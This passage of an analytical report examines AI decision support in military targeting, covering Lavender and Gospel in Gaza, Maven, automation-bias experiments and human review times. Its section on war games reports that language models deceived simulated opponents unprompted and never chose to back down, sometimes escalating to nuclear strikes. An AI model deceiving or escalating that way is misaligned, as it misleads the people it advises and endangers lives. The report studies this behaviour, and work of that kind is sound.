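Commanders then have to decide how much harm to accept. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked. A former legal adviser told The Washington Post that in 2014 the limit had been one civilian for a senior militant. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies making these decisions by category, and told the Guardian in April 2024 that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. If a fixed allowance did exist, people set it, and improving the software would not have made it stricter.

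### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of such programs in Gaza is the most widely discussed case of target nomination by software. Most of the public evidence about it comes from anonymous soldiers and the military's own statements. Sylvia points out that the IDF has not let outsiders examine the systems.

Accounts largely agree on what each tool does. Lavender gives people scores. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical targets, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerts operators when a person already marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. The London Review of Books says its contributor's own sources confirmed the wide use of all three, but it describes Gospel slightly differently, as a tool for finding where the people on Lavender's list live.

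Israel built these tools because it was running out of targets. A former chief of staff said in 2023 that analysts could produce about 50 new targets in Gaza a year before Gospel, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite official figures that give a total of 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war. Analysts had previously needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Staff who did this 50 times a year could not do it 100 times a day without many more people or much less work on each target.

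#### The 90 per cent figure

Abraham's investigation relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had flagged. They concluded that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists.

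The 90 per cent is therefore the precision of the flagged sample. It does not measure how many militants Lavender missed, and it is a much harder standard to meet than 90 per cent overall accuracy. In the invented population of a million, a program that flagged 90 per cent of combatants would reach 90 per cent precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2 per cent of civilians.

For a random sample of 400, sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. A much bigger problem is that the check applied to one threshold at one time. According to B., the number of people marked kept changing with the threshold, and a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 figure was a peak, so the threshold may have been looser then than it was for the sample. At 90 per cent precision, the list would have contained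 about 3,700 people who were not militants, and a looser threshold would probably have raised that number.

The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas, which ran Gaza's government, includes more people than its armed wing. One of Abraham's sources, who criticised Lavender as inaccurate, called the boundary vague and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong, counts as an operative. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained the program, the check could not reveal that the definition was wrong.

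#### How long people spent on each case

Abraham's article reports that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day this way and checked only that the person was male. Since the armed groups had no women in their military wings, a female name meant the program had probably made a mistake.

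Checking the target's sex could catch errors involving women, but it would let through every man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged. B. said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the new owner became the target. Neither the sex check nor an extra minute on the same record would have exposed most of these mistakes, because a reviewer would have had to find out who was carrying the phone.

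Some officers defended the practice. One argued that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on junior militants, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, which is a reasonable argument for using a program to rank cases for people to investigate, but not for skipping the investigation.

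The IDF rejected the account when the Guardian put it to them. They said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system or a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that the army used no AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist. A longer statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. It says that an analyst independently examines each of Gospel's suggestions, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

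Parts of both accounts could be true, because the IDF mostly describe what their procedures require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF's claim that no AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. It conflicts with the 2023 presentation from within Unit 8200, unless the tool it described was unrelated to Lavender and the army had stopped using it.

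Soon after the article appeared, Fortune (2024) noted that the article's sources were all anonymous and that Fortune could not verify their claims. The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours.

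In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the Post's report as a reason to think that the account of checks lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They are right about the commanders' responsibility, but the Post's report only partly supports them on the checks. It also says that at the start of the war the army reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and one source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

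The reports suggest that review varied widely between units and weeks, with some targets receiving hours of work and others almost none. The 20-second check was probably not the general rule, but it is hard to dismiss as an invention, since two separate investigations included accounts of checks that established only whether the target was male. Even if the IDF published an average review time, it would hide the cases that matter most.

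According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. A commander who did not know that a nomination came from a program had no reason to ask about the program's threshold and error rate.

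### Generating a course of action

Software can then turn a list of approved targets into a plan by searching possible combinations of units, weapons, routes and times, excluding those that break a rule, and scoring the rest against an objective.

An invented example shows why calculation helps. Artillery unit A can hit a radar in 4 minutes or a rocket launcher in 5. Unit B needs 6 minutes for the radar and 12 for the launcher. If an officer assigns the radar first and gives it to A, the faster unit, B is left with the launcher and the last shell lands after 12 minutes. If A takes the launcher and B takes the radar, both strikes finish within 6 minutes. With ten units and ten targets, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, far more than a staff could compare by hand.

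The fastest plan is best here only because someone made speed the objective. If the commander cares more about keeping unit A hidden, another plan may be better. A program also applies only the limits that people have entered. If nobody has entered that a village market opens at noon, the program may schedule the strike for noon and still rank that plan first. An officer reviewing a proposed plan therefore needs to see the objective and the limits used to produce it.

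Klare reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven now identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munitions. Users can identify a target and order the attack in one program. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that after a person approves, Maven can automatically send the target data and firing orders to artillery units.

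In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's large language model, Claude, to Maven. The combined system could rank targets by chosen criteria, review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. The US government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and other companies have taken over the role.

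In a conventional program that ranks targets, staff can look up the weight given to a radar and change it. A language model can turn a spoken request into a database search and summarise the results clearly, which is very useful to a tired officer. But if it also ranks the targets itself, there may be no weight to look up, and rewording the request may change the ranking. Its written explanation may not describe how the model produced the ranking. It is safer to have the language model set up the search and leave the ranking to a program whose weights staff can inspect.

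In the US Air Force's DASH trials, run since 2025, battle managers work on simulated combat problems with and without planning software from several developers. Speed and the number of options are easy to measure in such trials, but experienced judges have to decide whether each plan would have worked. Producing many plans quickly is of little help if staff must use the time saved to weed out the bad ones.

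### Planning tasks beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the US military should use decision support for much more than targeting. They start with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Communications and sensors also improved over those almost two decades, so Maven probably does not account for the whole difference, but even a fraction of it would be a large saving in staff.

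The first proposal concerns resupplying artillery units, which use up ammunition sooner when targeting becomes faster. Planners have to forecast demand, find out how much ammunition each unit has left, order more and arrange delivery. They do much of this by email, phone and spreadsheet, and the units' supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets that determine demand. If it also held data on stocks, transport and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.

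The second proposal is more ambitious. The US military plans most air attacks on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. One of the paper's authors saw how much this frustrated General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003. Planners can insert a few urgent targets, but moving a couple of dozen from next week to tomorrow means reassigning aircraft, crews, tankers and radio frequencies throughout the plan.

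Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine what software could do at each stage:

- Planners nominate and prioritise targets largely in Excel and PowerPoint, with different versions at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a target to the no-strike list and another keeps working from an old copy, the mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops. A shared database would remove much of this risk.
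- Allocating aircraft to missions resembles the scheduling that delivery companies do every day. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, and with review the stage might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.
- Writing the final orders, with their call signs, refuelling points and frequencies, is tedious work in which people easily make mistakes. It could become almost automatic.

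Military scheduling is only partly like parcel delivery, because an enemy can shoot at the aircraft and move the targets. A schedule that looks efficient may send every aircraft past the same air defence battery. Scheduling tasks are still good candidates for automation because they have right answers. Staff can check an ammunition order or a refuelling table against known quantities much more easily than they can check whether a man belongs to an armed group, and mistakes usually show up before anyone fires a weapon.

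The systems in both proposals do not exist yet, although parts may be in development. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than programming, because much of the information is in files that individual units keep in their own formats. They also warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate the people and time needed for the remaining judgements. A headquarters that has cut its planning staff from hundreds to twenty may be unable to plan by hand if the software fails.

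### Language models in war games

General-purpose language models can produce fluent text about tasks as different as ordering fuel and advising a president in a crisis. Researchers have used war games to see what the models do when the stakes are high.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes a study by Kenneth Payne of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and deceived them without being told to. None ever chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and some games included strategic nuclear attacks. High mutual credibility accelerated escalation in these games, contrary to deterrence theory, which holds that credible threats on both sides make war less likely.

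An earlier Stanford war game tested five language models. All five escalated, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers could not reliably predict when they would do so. The newer games used more capable models, so greater capability did not by itself produce restraint.

These results apply only indirectly to military advice. The models appear to have acted as decision-makers, whereas an adviser presents options to a person who can refuse them. A model may also act more aggressively in a game, where nobody dies, than it would advise in a real crisis, and its instructions can greatly change its behaviour. A direct test would give the same crisis to officers with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. It would also have to account for how people react to a machine's recommendations.

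A commander usually sees only three or four of the possible courses of action. If a model tends not to choose withdrawal or compromise when it plays the games, it may also leave them off the list when it advises. The commander could then approve the most restrained option on the list without learning that a more restrained one existed. Before armed forces use a model for planning, staff can test for this by giving it past crises in which backing down was the better choice and checking whether it proposes doing so.

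## How people use the recommendations they are given

People can err by following a software recommendation that is wrong or by rejecting one that is right. Critics of military AI worry mostly about people following wrong recommendations. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have also found signs that people reject correct ones, so a remedy that only makes people more suspicious of software could do harm.

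### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. An analyst might confirm the label "rocket launcher" even though the video shows a water tanker. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. If a program that flags signs of civilians near a target flags nothing, a tired officer may assume the area is empty and never look. Investigators have more trouble finding errors of omission because the records contain no bad recommendation.

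People can agree with a machine without being biased. If a program is right 95 times in 100 and an officer knows nothing else about the cases, the officer can do no better than accept every recommendation, even though 5 decisions in 100 will be wrong. To demonstrate bias, a researcher has to show that people followed wrong advice they could have recognised as wrong, or that they trusted a program more than its record justified.

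The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes incident as a military example, although the crew seem to have misread or overlooked the ship's accurate data rather than considered and rejected it. Aversion can also kill people if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school. Aversion attracts less attention than automation bias, perhaps because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

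### Why a reliable aid's errors are hard to catch

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that checking a good aid is unrewarding. A reviewer who checks 100 recommendations from a program that is right 80 times finds up to 20 mistakes and learns what they look like. If the program is right 99 times, the reviewer may have stopped looking closely before the one mistake appears.

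A more accurate aid may still be safer, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a weak aid is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, so 6 per cent of final decisions are wrong. A strong aid is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches only 10 per cent of the errors, so 1.8 per cent of final decisions are wrong. Each decision is more likely to be right with the strong aid, although its reviewer contributes almost nothing. The total harm depends on how the commander uses the improvement. If the strong aid allows the unit to process 10,000 targets instead of the 1,000 it processed with the weak aid, the number of wrong decisions rises from 60 to 180.

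A low rejection rate does not show whether the reviewer has stopped checking. A perfect reviewer of the strong aid would reject only 2 per cent of its recommendations, which on a monthly report would look much like the record of someone who approved everything without checking.

### The accuracy of a person with an aid

A short formula shows how the two mistakes combine. It applies to a task with two possible answers, such as "friend or enemy", in which the person answers first, then sees the aid's answer and may switch:

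final accuracy = h[1 − (1 − a)w] + (1 − h)ac

Here h is the person's own accuracy, a is the aid's accuracy, w is the chance that a person who was right switches to wrong advice, and c is the chance that a person who was wrong switches to correct advice. Automation bias raises w, and algorithm aversion lowers c.

The first half of the formula covers cases where the person starts out right. They stay right unless the aid is wrong, which has probability 1 − a, and they switch to its answer. The second half covers cases where the person starts out wrong. They end up right only if the aid is right and they accept the correction. If the aid is also wrong, it gives the same answer as the person, because there is only one wrong answer, so the mistake remains.

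Suppose the person is right 80 per cent of the time (h = 0.8) and the aid 90 per cent (a = 0.9). The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if the person uses the advice badly or well.

| | w = 0.3, c = 0.5 | w = 0.1, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 800 | 800 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 90 | 162 |
| Right at the end | 866 | 954 |

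In the first column, the final accuracy is 0.866. This is better than the person would do alone but worse than the aid, which would have got 900 cases right by itself. In the second column, the final accuracy is 0.954, which is better than either would do alone.

In the first column, aversion lowers the result more than automation bias does, because the aid is right in 180 of the 260 cases where it and the person disagree. If the person never followed wrong advice, the result would rise only from 866 to 890. If they accepted 90 per cent of the right corrections instead of half, it would rise to 938.

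Deferring to a weak aid does more harm than good. In the Maven tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and the software 60 per cent. If the task had been a choice between two answers and the errors had been independent, the software would have been wrong in nearly four out of five disagreements, so analysts who had learned to defer to it would have got much worse results.

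A person who accepts advice at a fixed rate, whether or not it is right, will have an accuracy between their own unaided accuracy and the aid's. To do better than both, they have to accept correct advice more often than incorrect advice, which requires some evidence of their own about each case.

The formula also assumes that the person and the aid make mistakes independently, which is false when both rely on the same records. Suppose all of the aid's errors come from outdated database entries, as with the old label on the school in Minab, and the person consults the same database. In the 1,000 cases, the person then makes the same 100 errors as the aid. The two agree in those cases, so the person has no disagreement to consider and the errors remain. The person makes another 100 mistakes alone and, with c = 0.9, corrects 90 of them. The final accuracy falls from 0.954 to 0.89.

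The formula also counts every mistake equally, but a commander would have to weigh a civilian marked as an enemy differently from an enemy marked as a civilian.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment on these questions to use a military scenario was *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's.

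After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the algorithm or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

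People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their score on an index of knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for people with some background, and 16 per cent for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

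The curve supports only part of this. Switching was the right decision when the advice was right, so a low switching rate could mean good judgement or stubbornness. Some accuracy results do support the researchers' interpretation. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

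People's confidence in their own ability mattered too. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. An adviser described as a well-tested human analyst persuaded more people than one described as a well-tested algorithm, but people preferred the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in training.

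The advice was much less reliable than described. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right and four were wrong, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time. Participants could not discover this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a claim about reliability, which is often the only information a military user has about it.

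### West Point cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. To see whether participants could have spotted bad advice, the researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the answer against a guide.

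Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the analysed trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in the 870 trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap.

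Cadets and civilians showed similar levels of algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

The second finding is less certain than it looks. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. The number of trials is about what we would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after seeing that the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice.

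Equal rejection rates could hide a large difference in how well cadets and civilians accepted corrections. Suppose the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, and that their first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, 77 per cent. They would then have had reason to switch in only about 59 of those 258 trials, and they switched in 29, or about half. On the same assumptions, civilians switched in about 78 of 380 such trials, or a fifth. These rough figures are only illustrative, because people are less accurate under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

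The difference in practice scores also makes the result on automation bias harder to interpret. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested, so some of what the study counts as automation bias in civilians was probably sensible. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

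The groups also differed in when they took part and where they came from. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots were far more common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but people's attitude to the advice may have changed in those three years. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

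The study also does not show that training caused the difference. Cadets scored higher on AI background, 0.41 against 0.25, but in the adjusted analysis this score did not predict who followed bad advice. West Point may teach people to check advice, or it may admit people who already do. Testing the same cadets before and after a course would help separate these explanations.

In one result that suggests good habits, cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Officers who respond to evidence of testing are easier to equip safely, if that evidence is accurate.

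The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to catch something the AI had failed to mention. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a small amount of course credit, and they were not tired, under fire or answerable to a commander who wanted more targets. Combat conditions could increase either mistake, and the study does not show which.

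### Earlier military experiments

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population", but research on the subject in military settings is considerably older. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision support, part of a line of research that included work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. An Australian experiment in August and September 2024 challenges the claim more directly, because it tested how trainee officers identified threats when given correct and incorrect AI labels.

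In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short video clips in the role of a gunner operating a weapon remotely. A stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot. The stranger might carry a rifle or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

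The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Participants seem to have relied on their own judgement of what they saw, which was not always reliable. In one set of clips they were far more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera. If the published figures come from an ordinary logit model, a standard way of estimating probabilities, they imply about 93 per cent correct decisions for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera in the sharper video. A correct "camera" label could have prevented many of the simulated shootings of strangers with cameras, but the results show no sign that it did.

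Dobos and colleagues warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate effect. The result applies best to soldiers who can see the person they might shoot, and less well to an analyst who has only a score derived from phone records and cannot check it against what they see.

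*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is a much larger study that used a replica of a targeting system to test something closer to that analyst's position. Its two experiments had 2,015 participants, all Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

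This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It can be reconciled with the accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza, which it seems to contradict. The experiment compared trust in software with trust in human analysts, so people who approve too many strikes from both sources would show no bias towards the machine. Soldiers can also be wary of an algorithm only if they know that one is involved, and in the reporting system that The Washington Post described, senior commanders were not always told. Finally, participants in an experiment have no quota of targets to fill.

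The Israeli and American studies measured different things. In the aircraft experiments, each answer was right or wrong, so researchers could count mistakes, but in the strike experiments they counted approvals. People who were reluctant to approve a strike that would kill many civilians might have been averse to a good recommendation, or they might have been making a sound decision about a bad one.

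### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers' views matter too, because cadets will not decide how armies use AI for many years. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it harmed, and who regulated it. After each scenario the officers rated their trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

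Their trust averaged 0.70 when the technology had the highest precision and 0.59 when its precision was moderate. They trusted it more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. Some degree of human control and international regulation also raised trust. An earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of working with machines in such a war.

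Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers have reasonable criteria. But the survey scenarios told officers how precise the technology was, which an officer looking at a ranked list of targets usually doesn't know. People can also express doubts about software and still accept its recommendation when they have only a minute to decide. The scenarios described a technology used by troops in the field, so the results reveal little about how the same officers would treat an AI adviser on strategy.

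### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers outside the military have run many more experiments, which allow a more general comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

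People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI outperformed about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The first column of the table above shows the same pattern, with scores of 800 for the person alone, 866 for the person with the aid and 900 for the aid alone.

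People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

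People would produce the hotel result if they accepted the AI's answer about 78 per cent of the time without being able to tell when it was right. Blindly accepting advice cannot explain the bird result, because it would have lowered people's accuracy from 81 towards 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

If this holds for armed forces, better software could mean that human reviewers start to worsen results on some tasks where they used to improve them. Analysts who outperformed Maven's older models could improve on their output, but analysts who are less accurate than a newer model may introduce more errors than they remove, at least in conditions well represented in its training data. That would not by itself justify removing them. The experiments measured performance on tasks with known answers,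 and an army may need a person for legal or ethical reasons, or because the model could fail suddenly in a new place. When a person must make the decision anyway, the useful comparison is with the same person working without AI, and on average AI clearly improved people's performance.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors probably remain.

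### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. They can then compare their own answer with the recommendation, and there is a record of whether the software changed their mind. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown a recommendation and an explanation. The designs that reduced this reliance most were also the ones people liked least. An army would probably meet the same resistance, because answering first uses some of the time the software is meant to save.

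People who answer before seeing a recommendation can still be misled by it. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered first, and some changed a right answer to a wrong one. Answering first also helps little if the person relies on the same faulty record as the software.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, although the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

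The effect of an explanation probably depends largely on whether it contains something a person can check. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes the matter no further. The guard does not need to understand the program, because the video is separate evidence. An explanation such as "movement pattern consistent with hostile intent" would give the guard nothing to test and might make the mistake more convincing.

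The Israeli experiments raise the same difficulty. Extra information made soldiers as willing to approve the software's recommendations as those of human analysts, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. Greater willingness to approve is an improvement if the recommendations are good. Researchers would have to include wrong recommendations to test whether the extra information helps soldiers reject them.

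A different approach is to divide the work between people and AI. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants made both kinds of mistake. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

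Mistakes in fact-checking do less harm than mistakes in targeting. If people reviewed only the targeting cases in which a model was unsure, nobody would check the cases in which it was confident but wrong, and confidence scores are least trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions. An army could more safely keep human approval for every strike and use the scores to decide which cases get an hour of review and which get ten minutes, while still giving the full hour to a random sample of the confident cases.

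Armed forces mention training more than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is still indirect. The nine-country survey and the West Point study suggest that people who know more about AI, or who have military training, use advice better, but neither study assigned people to training at random. A proper trial would train half of a group and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

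The formula suggests that instructors running such a trial need to record both w, the rate at which people accept bad advice, and c, the rate at which they accept good advice. A course that teaches only suspicion will lower w but may also lower c. With the accurate aid in the table, reducing w from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 16 right answers per 1,000 cases, and a fall in c from 0.5 to 0.4 would cancel that gain. Units could measure both rates during exercises by mixing in cases with known answers, including some images in which the software missed a vehicle or a group of civilians and raised no alert.

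## Human review at high speed: Maven, Iran and Somalia

Participants in these experiments judged only a short series of cases. In an air campaign, staff may have to approve hundreds of targets in a day, and more the next day. The time they can spend on each target depends on how many reviewers there are and how much of the work they or their software have already done.

### How much time each target gets

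Suppose ten teams at a time review 1,000 targets over 24 hours. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each target. With eight-hour shifts, this takes thirty teams. If they reject one target in ten, they have to review 1,111 to approve 1,000, which leaves about 13 minutes for each.

A single commander reviewing all 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. In practice, commanders delegate many approvals or sign a whole list at once, so the check on any one target depends mostly on the teams below them.

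Preparing targets in advance leaves more time to review new ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are fixed sites whose folders staff completed months ago, and only 100 are new. If a team needs six minutes to recheck a prepared target, the 900 rechecks take 5,400 of the 14,400 minutes that ten teams have in a day, leaving 90 minutes for each new target. According to Albergotti, American reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the ten teams spent the full 48 hours rechecking the prepared sites, they would have 32 minutes for each and could spend the whole day of the attack on the new ones.

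| How ten teams use their time | Minutes per prepared target | Minutes per new target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 1,000 on the day | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Six-minute recheck of prepared targets on the day | 6 | 90 |
| Prepared targets rechecked in the 48 hours before | 32 | 144 |

A count of 1,000 targets in a day therefore does not show that anyone hurried. But analysts can only confirm what is true when they do the work. If they spent twenty hours on a building's folder in 2015 and the building changed use in 2016, only the team that spends six minutes on the folder before the attack could discover the change.

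### Twenty people against two thousand

Software can also shorten the work on each target. The best-known measure is the claim that 20 people using Maven did as much work as 2,000 people did in 2003. It comes from Probasco's 2024 study of Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Soldiers practised finding, identifying and prioritising targets and assigning them to units, first in simulations and finally with live rounds fired at practice targets.

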